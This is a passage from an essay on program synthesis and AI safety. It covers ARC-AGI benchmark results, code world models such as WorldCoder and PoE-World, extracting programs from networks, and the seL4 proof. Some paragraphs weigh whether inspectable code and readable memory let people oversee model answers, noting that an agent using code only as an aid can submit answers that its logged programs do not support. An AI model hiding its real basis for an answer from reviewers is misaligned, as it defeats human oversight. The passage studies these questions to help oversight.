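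0 0 0  →  0 0 0        0 0 7  →  0 0 0        0 0 2  →  ? ? ?
0 0 0     0 3 0        0 0 0     5 0 7        1 0 0     ? ? ?
```

Most people would see coloured cells falling to the bottom. In the test grid, the 4 lands on top of the 1 and the two 2s move down together. The rows of the answer are therefore 0 0 0, 4 0 2 and 1 0 2, and every cell must be right for an answer to count.

*ARC Prize 2024* (2024), a technical report on that year's competition, distinguishes two approaches. In induction, the solver finds a program that turns each demonstration input into its output, then runs it on the test input. Such a program might move the empty cells in each column to the top and keep the coloured cells in order below them. In transduction, the solver predicts the output grid directly, for example by giving a language model the demonstrations and the test input. Only induction produces a program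 that a person can read, check and run on other grids.

A program that empties each column and puts its first colour in the bottom cell also reproduces both demonstrations. On the test grid, however, it gives 4 0 2 in the bottom row and loses the 1 and one of the 2s.

*Neural-guided, Bidirectional Program Search for Abstraction and Reasoning* (2021) explains Chollet's argument that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, rather than skill at any particular task. Neural networks usually learn a rule from many examples, but two or three can be enough to identify a short program, because few short programs fit them. The program then applies the rule exactly. This was a good reason to expect program search to do well on ARC. Chollet still expected networks to narrow the search and recognise patterns, while programs provided reasoning and abstraction, according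 to Turing Post.

### From hand-built search to o3

The winner of the first ARC competition, in 2020, wrote a collection of grid transformations by hand and had a computer try combinations of them. This solved about 20 per cent of the hidden tasks. The language model GPT-3 solved none that year, and its successor GPT-4o solved only 5 per cent in 2024, according to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* by ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the benchmark and its competitions.

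Hand-built search needs people to think of the right transformations, and long programs remain hard to find. The 2021 paper on bidirectional search tried to reduce both problems by applying DreamCoder's library learning and proposing to search from the output as well as the input. For example, if the output grid is the input next to its mirror image, a solver can cut the output in half and then only has to explain the mirrored half. In the ideal case, a six-step program with 20 choices per step requires two searches through 8,000 possibilities instead of one through 64 million. The paper claimed only incremental progress on ARC.

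Language models made program search much more effective because they can write plausible programs in an ordinary programming language such as Python. In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had GPT-4o write thousands of candidate programs for each task and refine the promising ones. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists his score as 43.0 per cent and the cost as $40,000. GPT-4o scored 5 per cent without the search.

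Greenblatt's score comes from a semi-private test set, which ARC Prize doesn't publish but shows to commercial models when it tests them. ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* gives the set's size as 100 tasks. If all $40,000 went on these tasks, he spent about $400 on each. ARC also has public tasks, on which anyone can tune a system, and fully private ones for competitions. Scores on different sets are not strictly comparable.

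*How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*, by the software entrepreneur Jeremy Berman, describes an evolutionary search in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote Python functions and Berman's system tested them on each task's demonstrations. The system then put the best functions into the prompts for the next round. It generated up to 500 functions per task and solved 53.6 per cent of the semi-private tasks at a total cost of $2,900, or about $29 per task.

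Kevin Ellis, the lead researcher on DreamCoder, and his colleagues compared the two approaches more directly in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (2024). They trained two networks with the same design on the same puzzles, one to write programs and the other to predict outputs directly. The networks solved different puzzles. Writing programs worked better for exact calculations and for combining several ideas, while direct prediction worked better for vaguer visual concepts.

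The best systems of 2024 combined program synthesis with neural networks. *ARC Prize 2024* reports that the best score for either approach alone was around 40 per cent, while the winning competition team, the ARChitects, reached 53.5 per cent. By these figures, a developer who accepted only programs would have solved about a quarter fewer puzzles. That may overstate the loss, because Berman's system scored as well as the ARChitects on a different test set and, by his own account, Python functions produced its answers. *ARC Prize 2024*, however, classes his system as a combination.

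OpenAI's o3-preview beat Berman's record two weeks later. The model reasons at length in text before it answers, and outputs a grid rather than a program. It scored 75.7 per cent on the semi-private set, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computing. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), which introduces a harder second version of the benchmark, estimates that the two runs cost $200 and $20,000 per task. The cheaper run cost about seven times as much as Berman's search, so the result doesn't show which approach was better at equal cost. OpenAI had also trained the model on ARC's public training tasks.

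### Program search on ARC-AGI-2

Program search briefly regained the lead on the harder puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. When Eric Pang described his system on his Substack, ctpang, in 2025, no frontier model scored above 16 per cent on them. Pang's system scored 26.0 per cent for $476, or about $4 for each of the 120 semi-private tasks. It is based on DreamCoder, but a language model writes the programs. When the system solves a task, it adds Python programs to a library, and the language model can use them as a starting point for harder tasks. DreamCoder instead extracts shared functions from several solutions.

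A few weeks later, Berman scored 29.4 per cent, 3.4 percentage points more than Pang, with a system that was harder to check. In *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, he explains that he had replaced Python with English. His system evolves written instructions, and a language model follows them to produce the grid. English can describe a vague visual pattern that would be awkward to program. People can read the instructions but can't verify them the way they can verify code, because two language models might follow the same instructions differently, whereas a computer runs a Python program the same way every time. The system cost about $30 per task, over seven times as much as Pang's.

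ARC Prize called 2025 the year of the refinement loop, referring to systems that repeatedly criticise and improve a candidate solution. One such system, from the company Poetiq, scored 54 per cent for about $30 per task. Claude Opus 4.5 by itself scored 37.6 per cent for $2.20 per task. In the official competition, where teams work within a small computing budget, the winner scored 24 per cent on the private tasks for $0.20 each.

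*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that mixes the two approaches by generating candidate solutions separately through text, images and code. A judge model then evaluates the reasoning for all the candidates together and selects an answer. The judge can select a correct answer that only a minority of the candidates give, which a majority vote would reject. Land also found that refining answers step by step made the candidates less diverse and the results worse. The system outputs a grid, which may have no program behind it if the judge selects a candidate generated through text or images.

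The table compares results on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-2.

| System | Score | Cost per task | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pang | 26.0% | $3.97 | Python program, which produces the answer |
| Berman (2025) | 29.4% | $30.40 | English instructions, which a model follows |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 | Answer only |
| Land | 72.9% | $38.99 | Answer that a judge model selects |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.1% | $2.74 | Answer only |

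Land's system beat the best single model of its time, GPT-5.2 Pro, by almost 19 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 then came within a point of Land's system at about a fourteenth of the cost, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. Opus 4.5 had earlier overtaken Pang's system within months at about half the cost. These comparisons favour newer models, but a search built on the newer model might also have improved, so they don't show that the search had become useless.

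The company Imbue (2026) used an evolutionary search over programs to multiply the ARC-AGI-2 score of Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, by 2.8. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the search reached 95 per cent. These are the company's own figures, for the public tasks, and the search costs more than asking the model once. The results still show that a system can give nearly all its ARC-AGI-2 answers by running code, if it has a strong enough language model to write it.

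### Chollet's laboratory

In January 2025 Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, launched Ndea, a laboratory that combines deep learning with program synthesis. The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI* calls this approach unconventional among AI companies. In a company description reprinted by the job site Zero G Talent, Ndea says that every leading AI laboratory has begun to explore program synthesis, but that most regard it as a small component. Ndea considers program synthesis and deep learning equally important, and compares the state of program synthesis in 2025 to that of deep learning in about 2012, just before deep learning began to advance rapidly.

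In program synthesis, people have to design a programming language for each area, and it may be of no use in another. In *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages*, Macfarlane, Bonnet (who works at Ndea) and colleagues (2026) instead use a language that a neural network interprets. They search for programs by gradient methods, the small step-by-step improvements that also train networks. This could make the search easier, but it weakens the safety argument for programs. Python code does the same thing on any computer with a correct interpreter, but if a network determines what each instruction means, a reader has to understand the network as well as the program.

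ARC Prize's list of results from June to November 2026 includes no system from Ndea. The laboratory's approach may still prove useful on problems with few examples, but ARC does not yet provide evidence for it.

### Neural networks in late 2026

Large models now score close to the maximum on the first two versions of ARC. As of 20 November 2026, ARC Prize listed ten models scoring above 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had the highest score, 95.8 per cent, and scored 98.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1. The list does not include costs, so it cannot show how accurate these models would be on Pang's budget of $4 per task.

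Small networks have improved too. Cognizant trained one with 75 million weights that solved about 76 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks. Training it and generating the answers took a little over four hours on a single processor. The researchers had built it to supply candidate grids for an evolutionary search guided by another network, but the search didn't work well and the first network solved tasks better by itself. It predicts grids directly, without a program, which is evidence against the idea that learning from a few demonstrations requires explicit programs. But its designers built it around ARC's grids and trained it on many altered versions of ARC's examples, and it solved only about 17 per cent of ARC-AGI-2.

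ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games that have no instructions, so a player has to explore, discover the goal and plan moves. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the score for a level is the square of human actions divided by AI actions, up to a maximum of 1. If a person needs 10 actions and the AI needs 20, the AI gets 25 per cent. Trying everything at random therefore scores almost nothing. People could solve all the games, but the best model at launch scored 0.37 per cent.

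Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed in September, with scores that differed greatly depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to the games. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model writes. The provider's harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best results of 62.7 per cent for $26,098 with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent for $18,817 with the provider's.

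The harness had already affected an earlier model's results. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game when it kept its reasoning and compressed its history. No frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of that game. ARC Prize's November list shows GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1 per cent, without naming the harness. It shows GPT-6 at 99.95 per cent, which matches the score with the provider's harness, so the newer scores are probably comparable with the 99.9 per cent rather than the 62.7 per cent.

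These scores may exaggerate how well the models would handle entirely new problems. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so the company could have trained it on similar games. On a private set of puzzle games by the researcher Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8, and it did worse in one game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. These results don't establish that Anthropic trained for the benchmark, but they are a reason to test models on puzzles whose format nobody has published.

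Hand-designed aids can have the same weakness. With a hand-built harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a familiar game and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one in tests with Duke University. A program's success on known tasks may come from its designers' knowledge of them.

### Models that write code as they solve

GPT-6 Astra is a neural network, but its notes in the standard harness resemble a small programming language. One plan reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered list of changes to two coloured mechanisms. ARC Prize calls this an algebraic shorthand, not a full programming language. A person could learn to read it, but no interpreter defines its meaning, and the notes may omit things that influenced a move.

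When ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code, Astra wrote programs. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it created `maze_solver.py`, then added programs for combat and for the patrols, and another that compared its predictions with what happened. A network proposes programs and the computer runs them, which is close to what Chollet had in mind, and nobody had to design the language or the search.

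Other developers have built agents that depend on such programs. ARC Prize lists one called baseline1, which writes a Python model of each game, checks it and uses it to plan. It reportedly scored 99.0 per cent in July 2026 for $400. Another, OPINE-World, has one agent play while a second rewrites the game model and looks for errors in it, and it scored 78.4 per cent for $1,040. But writing code does not guarantee a good result. DreamTeam, which also builds a runnable model of the game, scored 38.1 per cent and cost $18,000. TELL, which mainly keeps notes in a text file, scored slightly higher for $1,406.

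The developers reported these scores themselves, for the 25 public games, which developers can study while they build a system. The Duke result shows how badly a system can do when the game changes. If baseline1 could repeat its result on hidden games, it would be much cheaper than Astra. Baseline1 cost about $16 per game, whereas Astra's 99.9 per cent cost about $342 for each of the 55 semi-private games. ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game.

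For safety, the systems now differ mainly in whether the answer depends on code that people can inspect. In Pang's system, the final program produces the answer, so a reviewer can keep the program and discard the network. With baseline1, a reviewer can check the model of the game, but the agent still controls when to use it. When Astra uses code only as an aid, it can ignore the result and submit something else, which a log of every program it ran would not rule out.

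### Accuracy at equal cost

To measure the alignment tax on readable answers, researchers would have to test the same model on the same tasks with the same budget, with and without requiring it to produce each answer by running a program. None of the comparisons above does this. Imbue kept the model the same but spent more on the search, and most of the others changed both the model and the budget.

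Some public results for ARC-AGI-2 come closer. Wizwand's *Reasoning on ARC-AGI public evaluation set V2* lists a system from Confluence Lab that executes code and scores 97.9 per cent for $11.77 per task. Squeeze Evolve, which recombines candidate solutions and appears not to rely on running code, scores 97.5 per cent for $5.93. The set has 120 tasks, so the two scores differ by less than one task. If the systems were otherwise alike, running code would have about doubled the cost, a performance tax of nearly 100 per cent by Leike's measure of extra computing. But they also differ in their search methods, and possibly in their language models, so this estimate is rough. Imbue's system also executes code, and scores 95.1 per cent for $8.71 per task.

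The two Astra results suggest a different kind of alignment tax, which comes from requiring readable memory. At its highest reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7 per cent for $26,098 when it could carry forward only visible notes, and 98.6 per cent for $17,332 when it also kept its hidden reasoning. A developer who insisted on readable memory would have paid about 50 per cent more for a much lower score. However, ARC Prize designed the standard harness, which kept only visible notes, for fair comparison rather than oversight. The provider's harness also handles long conversations better, which may explain part of the gap. The gap might be smaller with a harness designed to make notes both readable and complete.

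ARC is also an unusually favourable test for programs. The grids are exact, mistakes are harmless, and each demonstration provides an immediate check. Ellis and his colleagues found that direct prediction was better for vaguer visual concepts, which are common in the tasks people would want AI to do outside puzzles. Requiring AI to answer only with code would probably reduce accuracy more on those tasks than on ARC.

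A developer could reduce the alignment tax by using the strongest available model and asking it for a program along with each answer. A gatekeeper would accept the answer only if the program reproduced the demonstrations and the model's test output. The model need not have used the program to find its answer, because the reviewer would rely on the program. The tax would then be the correct answers for which the model could not write a program, plus the computing needed to write the other programs. Models that score above 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 make this experiment practical. However, a program could pass and still have the wrong rule, as the falling-cells puzzle shows.

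## World models and learned skills written as code

Some of the agents that played ARC-AGI-3 wrote a Python model of each game and planned their moves inside it. Such models connect the two families of designs, because an open agency needs a world model that people can inspect, and program synthesis may be able to supply one. In the systems described here, a language model writes a program that predicts the result of each action, and a conventional planner uses the program to choose what to do. These systems have learned to model games and simulated households from very little data. But the programs are tested only on how well they predict, and a program can pass these tests while omitting a rule that matters.

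### WorldCoder and the locked door

Tang, Key and Ellis (2024), in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, describe an environment as a set of objects with named properties. A door, for example, has a position and two yes-or-no fields for whether it is open and whether it is locked. The agent learns in a loop:

1. It takes at least 10 exploratory actions and records the state before each one, the action, the state afterwards and any reward.
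2. GPT-4 reads a sample of these records and writes two Python functions. One predicts the next state and the other predicts the reward.
3. The system runs the functions on all the records. If a prediction is wrong, GPT-4 receives the program and the records that contradict it, and tries to repair the code.
4. A planner searches for actions that reach the goal according to the program. The agent takes the first of them, or a random action 5 per cent of the time.
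5. The agent records the result and returns to step 3 if the program no longer fits.

The program must also satisfy an optimism condition, which requires that at least one sequence of actions lead to the goal in the model. An invented example shows what the two requirements do. The agent has to get through a door, and GPT-4's first program contains this rule:

```
if action == "open" and facing_door:
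    door.open = True
```

The agent tries the door, which is locked, and it stays shut. The program predicted `door.open = True` and the record says `False`, so GPT-4 adds a condition:

```
if action == "open" and facing_door and not door.locked:
    door.open = True
```

This version fits every record, but it contains no way to unlock a door, so the planner cannot reach the goal and the optimism condition fails. GPT-4 therefore has to guess a rule that would make success possible:

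```
if action == "open" and facing_door:
    if door.locked and carrying_key:
        door.locked = False
    if not door.locked:
        door.open = True
```

The planner now sends the agent to fetch the key. If the key works, the model is good enough for this level. If not, the agent has a new record that refutes the guess.

Tang and colleagues prove that the agent reaches its goal within *D* × (*K* + 1) actions, where *D* is the largest number of actions needed to get from any state to any other, and *K* is the largest number of independent observations that could each refute a program. With *D* = 20 and *K* = 5, the limit is 120 actions. The proof assumes that the planner is perfect, the environment has no randomness, and the true rules are among the programs under consideration. It also assumes that mistakes are harmless, since the agent discovers each error by acting on it.

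In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, WorldCoder built a working model of the game from 50 actions. Deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error, needed more than a million steps to learn levels with two boxes. WorldCoder had an advantage because it used GPT-4, whose training data almost certainly included material about Sokoban. That doesn't fully explain the result, because an agent that asked a language model to choose each move solved only about 15 per cent of the basic levels, and WorldCoder also learned a version to which the researchers had added teleporters. Writing the model cost about $15, after which the agent could keep playing without further calls to GPT-4.

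The researchers also tested the agent in Minigrid, a set of small worlds with keys and doors, and AlfWorld, a simulated household. In AlfWorld, the agent usually needed about 20 exploratory steps before its first reward, and its model grew to more than 250 lines of code. The agent learned, for instance, that a robot cannot take an object out of a closed container. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a similar method that uses tree search to guide the writing and debugging of the code.

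### PoE-World and hundreds of small programs

WorldCoder looks for one program that explains everything, which becomes very difficult as an environment gets more complicated. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, use hundreds of small programs instead. Each one, called an expert, covers a single regularity, such as "a player who touches a skull dies". The model combines them by multiplying their probabilities:

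P(next observation | history) ∝ ∏<sub>i</sub> p<sub>i</sub>(next observation | history)<sup>θ<sub>i</sub></sup>.

Here p<sub>i</sub> is the prediction of expert *i*, and the weight θ<sub>i</sub> determines how much it counts. An expert whose rule doesn't apply gives every outcome the same probability, so it has no effect on the result.

Suppose a player's horizontal speed can be −2, 0 or 2. One expert covers pressing "left" and gives these speeds probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Another covers touching a wall and gives 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Their weights, used as exponents, are 1 and 2. If the player presses "left" while touching a wall, the products are 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.008, 0.1 × 0.8² = 0.064 and 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 11, 88 and 1 per cent, so the model predicts that the player will most likely stop.

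PoE-World starts with a recording of less than a minute of play (under 1,000 frames). A language model reads short stretches of it and writes experts. An optimiser then finds the expert weights that make the recorded observations most probable, and the system deletes experts with very low weights. The system repeats these steps as the agent plays and collects more observations.

The researchers tested it on two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, and on altered versions with more objects and new layouts. The main neural baseline was PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A Pong score is the agent's points minus its opponent's, in a game to 21. In Montezuma's Revenge, 100 points means the agent collected the first key.

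| Method | Pong | Altered Pong | Montezuma's Revenge | Altered Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| WorldCoder | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PoE-World, at most 3,000 steps | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

PoE-World learned far more from little data, but it still lost at Pong by 12 points, and PPO overtook it after more than a million steps. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare, PPO never scored. The recording for that game also contained no reward, so PoE-World had to plan a route to the key from what it had learned about ladders, platforms and skulls.

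On random frames from Montezuma's Revenge, the system predicted the whole next observation correctly only 31 per cent of the time. It also learns hard constraints that exclude physically impossible scenes. Without them, accuracy was almost the same, at 30 per cent, but the planner succeeded in 2 of 9 attempts instead of 5. A model's average accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to how well a planner will do with it.

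### Board and card games

*Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a system that gives a language model a game's written rules as well as examples of play. The system first records five games. Gemini 2.5 Pro then writes Python functions that list the legal moves, compute the next state, detect the end of the game and calculate the score. The system turns each recorded move into automatic tests and returns any error messages to Gemini, which revises the code until every test passes or the budget runs out. Before each move, a planner uses the program to simulate 1,000 possible continuations.

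Card games need another function because a player cannot see the opponent's hand. Gemini writes this function, which guesses a sequence of hidden events, such as how the cards were dealt. The system checks the guess by running it through the game model and comparing the result with what the player saw.

The researchers used ten games, four of which they had invented so that Gemini could not have seen them in training. In every game except Hand of War, an invented card game, the planner with the code model did at least as well as Gemini choosing its own moves. In the five games without hidden information, it was also about as strong as the same planner with the true rules. In gin rummy, the planner kept up only because Gemini played very badly. The code for that game was still wrong after 500 calls to Gemini, with a test accuracy that the paper gives as 79 per cent in one place and 75 per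 cent in another.

Code that passed all the tests was not always right. In a harder version of the experiment, where the recordings left out the hidden information, the code for a bargaining game passed every test from the five recorded games but only 67 per cent of tests from new games.

### From a trained network to a program

All these systems depend on a language model that has read a great deal of human code. A different route is to train a network on examples first and extract its algorithm afterwards, as Tegmark and Omohundro hoped to do. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated this for small recurrent networks, which read a list one element at a time and carry forward a few numbers called the hidden state. Their method, MIPS, has four steps:

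1. It searches for the smallest network that learns the task perfectly.
2. It rewrites the weights in a simpler form that preserves what the network does, and rounds those that are almost whole numbers.
3. It looks for a pattern in the hidden states and translates them into bits or whole numbers. The network then becomes a lookup table.
4. It searches for short formulas that reproduce the table and puts them into a Python program.

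For example, hidden states at 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are all separated by multiples of 1.5. MIPS can write them as 1.5*k* + 0.2 and replace them with *k* = 1, 2, 4 and 5. When a network had learned to add binary numbers, its hidden states formed four clusters, one for each combination of an output digit and a carry. The extracted program amounts to the method children learn at school:

```
output = a XOR b XOR carry
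carry  = 1 if a + b + carry > 1 else 0
```

This is the adder that Tegmark's team proved correct with Dafny. They had to do that part by hand.

MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks, or 52 per cent. GPT-4 Turbo, which saw examples and wrote code directly, solved 30. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not, so together they solved 43. The 52 per cent covers only the conversion of trained networks into code, because the researchers had removed every task that their networks failed to learn perfectly. The tasks were simple, such as adding the last three numbers in a list. MIPS converted the network that added binary numbers but none of those that added in bases 3 to 7. It failed when the hidden states were too noisy to sort into exact values, or when a network used continuous quantities, as one did to find the most common number in a list.

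These networks carried forward at most 81 numbers, and a language model is vastly larger. The result supports Tegmark and Omohundro's conjecture for tiny networks with exact tasks, but it is little evidence of whether anyone could convert a language model's knowledge into code. Michaud and colleagues named transformers, the type of network behind language models, as an obvious next step. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) cites their work and applies program synthesis to attention, one of the main components of a transformer.

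### A perfect test score and a missing rule

A world model for a safety proof should be a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows for everything the real environment can do. The last version of the door program isn't one, because every key opens every door in it. If the agent has seen only one key and one door, this fits all its records. A cautious model would allow for an untested key either opening an untested door or failing to. A plan to escape from a fire then couldn't rely on the key working, and a plan to keep toxic gas in a room couldn't rely on it failing. WorldCoder's optimism condition instead favours a model in which the plan succeeds, which is sensible for exploring a game but dangerous for checking whether an action is safe.

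Piriyakulkij and colleagues use "over-approximate" to mean that PoE-World's predictions of possible futures tend to be vague. They add noise so that unlikely outcomes keep some probability, but nothing guarantees that these probabilities are high enough. A hard constraint learned from a few recordings could also exclude something that can happen.

Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, measured how much one missing rule can harm a planner's play. The study used a small board game with a tiebreak that decided only 2.5 per cent of randomly played games but about half of the games between competent players. A program without the tiebreak rule could pass its tests with 100 per cent accuracy, and it was right about more than 98 per cent of the states that its planner examined. Yet the planner won only 40.4 per cent of its games, compared with 49.5 per cent for a planner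 whose program included the rule.

If a rule affects a fraction *r* of random games, then *N* random test games all miss it with a probability of (1 − *r*)<sup>*N*</sup>. The expected harm is

danger = (cost of not knowing the rule) × (1 − *r*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

If a rule matters in 2.5 per cent of random games (*r* = 2.5 per cent), the chance of missing it is 60 per cent with 20 test games and less than 1 per cent with 200. But if it matters in only one random game in 100,000, the chance of missing it is 98 per cent even with 2,000 test games. Missing a rule in a board game means losing a few matches, but in a world model for a powerful AI system, the missing rule might be the one that makes a catastrophe possible.

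Random tests support a limited guarantee. If a program makes an error in a fraction *q* of random games, its chance of passing *N* random games that weren't used to write it is at most e<sup>−*qN*</sup>. So if it passes 2,000 such games, one can be 95 per cent confident that *q* is below ln(20)/2,000, or 0.15 per cent. This bound applies only to random play, and a competent planner doesn't play at random. Aguilar Martín built a second game in which a faulty function for inferring hidden information passed all 8,156 checks and then lost every match. Replacing one of the 2,000 random test games with a game by a competent player exposed the fault.

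That remedy requires a trusted player who already reaches the states the planner will reach, and such a player may not exist for an AI system more capable than people. An adversarial search for errors found the same fault without a trusted player after examining only 17 states, but such a search can take exponential time in larger games. Both methods also need access to the true game to check the model against it.

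In Aguilar Martín's experiments, more examples did not repair the first program. The language models translated the rules they were given but never worked out the missing rule from recorded games. This is one preprint about a few small games, and WorldCoder did learn new rules from experience, so the result may not hold generally. But it suggests that a model written from existing scientific knowledge, as Dalrymple expects most of his world model to be, could omit whatever that knowledge omits.

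### Beyond games

Code has an advantage over neural networks for long plans, because a network's small errors build up from step to step and a program with the right rules makes none. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) reports that checked programs stayed exact over 20 steps, while the errors of a language model and a small trained network accumulated until their predictions were useless. The paper limits this claim to environments whose state and rules people can write down as symbols, and leaves pixel-based environments to learned models.

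Even Atari games pose this problem. PoE-World relies on a separate tool to identify the objects in each frame, and the researchers could not run the full set of Atari games because they had to patch the tool by hand for each one. *Mind-Studio* (2026) extends code models to three more Atari games, Alien, Assault and Skiing, and also represents them as objects. A power station or a hospital would need a similar translation from sensors to symbols, and a proof about the code would not cover mistakes in that translation. *Code World Model* (2026) describes a system that works in the opposite direction, from code to images. A coding agent controls the events of an open visual world through a program, and a learned video model turns them into images. But this system generates its own world, so it does not have to match an existing one as a safety model does.

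Software is a more promising place to start, because its state is already symbolic. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes code that models websites as finite-state machines, which have a fixed list of states and exact rules for moving between them. A verifier could explore every state of a small model. Engineers could also compare the model with the real website as often as they liked and reset the website after an error, which they couldn't do with an epidemic.

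Language models can write the code cheaply. Aguilar Martín spent about $2 on all the experiments, and *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) describes training small language models to write it. Most of the alignment tax would therefore come from showing that the code is correct.

### Readable code and reviewed code

Dalrymple's scientific sufficiency hypothesis requires people to understand the whole world model, which takes more than readable code. Tang and colleagues describe their Sokoban program as understandable to people, but they judged it by how well the agent played, which doesn't test whether people can understand it. PoE-World's model of Montezuma's Revenge, a 1980s video game, has more than 4,000 lines. A reviewer who read 200 lines an hour would need at least 20 hours, and reading each expert separately would not be enough.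 In the wall example, the rule for pressing "left" is easy to understand, but the player stops because another rule has a larger weight.

Code extracted from networks can be even harder to read. To add the last five numbers in a list, MIPS produced a program full of constants such as 198, −11 and 483 when run without its simplification step. With that step, the program stores the five numbers and adds them. Both are short Python functions, but a reviewer who could approve the second in a minute might never be sure about the first.

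Tang and colleagues suggest giving WorldCoder a library of reusable code like DreamCoder's. Reviewers could then check the code that models doors, for example, only once, but they would still have to check that doors work the same way in each new environment.

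## Verified software and machine-written proofs

Engineers have been proving ordinary programs correct for decades, so there are records of how much work a proof takes. Before AI could help, the proof for seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 20 person-years. By late 2026, language models were writing proofs about short programs for a dollar or two each. People still have to check that the specification is right, and the proofs don't cover the neural networks that write them.

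### The proof of seL4

An operating system's kernel controls the hardware and keeps programs from interfering with each other. seL4 is a microkernel, so its designers kept as much code as they could out of the kernel. It consists of 8,700 lines in the programming language C and 600 in assembly language. Klein et al. (2009) proved that the C code does only what an abstract specification allows. When both are written in the same notation, the specification is about a third as long as the code.

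The proof uses a relation R to compare the program's states with the specification's. Suppose R holds between a specification state σ and a program state s, and the program can move from s to s′. The team had to show that the specification allows a move from σ to some σ′ for which R holds between σ′ and s′. If R holds at the start, it then holds after every step, so the program never does anything the specification forbids. The team did this twice, once between the specification and a more detailed design, and once between that design and the C code.

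Most of the work went into invariants, like the limit on the drug pump's running total. The team proved more than 150, including that every reference the kernel might use points to an object of the expected type. Many invariants depend on one another, so a change to one part of the kernel can affect proofs about others.

The proof implies that the kernel never crashes, never enters an infinite loop and cannot be subverted by a malformed request. This holds whatever the programs running on it do, because the model allows them to behave in any way. But the proof assumes that the C compiler, the assembly code and the hardware work correctly, and it omits 1,200 lines of code that start the system. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues later extended the proof to the compiled code, so it no longer assumes a correct compiler. They also proved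 that the kernel enforces access rights. The proof still assumes that the hardware works correctly, so an attack like Rowhammer is still possible.

The table shows how much labor the work took. Hours per line are calculated by converting each total at 1,760 working hours a year and dividing by the 8,700 lines of C.

| Work | Person-years | Hours per line |
|---|---|---|
| Designing and writing seL4 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
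| Standard estimate for an ordinary system of this size | 4 | 0.8 |
| Proof specific to seL4 | 11 | 2.2 |
| Research and general proof tools | 9 | 1.8 |
| Klein et al.'s forecast for the proof of another such kernel | 6 | 1.2 |

The kernel and the proof specific to it took 13.2 person-years, 3.3 times the estimate for ordinary software. That is a development tax of 230 per cent, or about 455 per cent including the tools. Klein et al. expected a second kernel to take 8 person-years in total, which would reduce the tax to 100 per cent. The proof has 200,000 lines, about 27 for each of the 7,500 lines of C it covers.

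seL4 was cheap compared with other software for critical uses. Klein et al. cite an industry rule of thumb of $10,000 per line for a high level of security certification, which would put seL4 at $87 million. At an assumed $200,000 per person-year, seL4 and its proof cost about $4.4 million. Verifying the C code also revealed 144 defects, after ordinary use and porting to another processor had revealed 16.

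The certiKOS hypervisor, which runs several operating systems on one machine, has about 9 lines of proof per line of code, and the RockSalt browser sandbox has 100. CompCert, a verified C compiler, took only three person-years. One likely reason is that its specification is simple, since the compiled program must do what the original does. A kernel has no comparably short specification.

Verified programs are usually somewhat slower too. seL4 takes 227 processor cycles to pass a message, about 10 per cent more than a similar unverified kernel. Engineers make programs fast by adding special code for common cases, and each case needs its own proof.

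### HACMS and the Red Team

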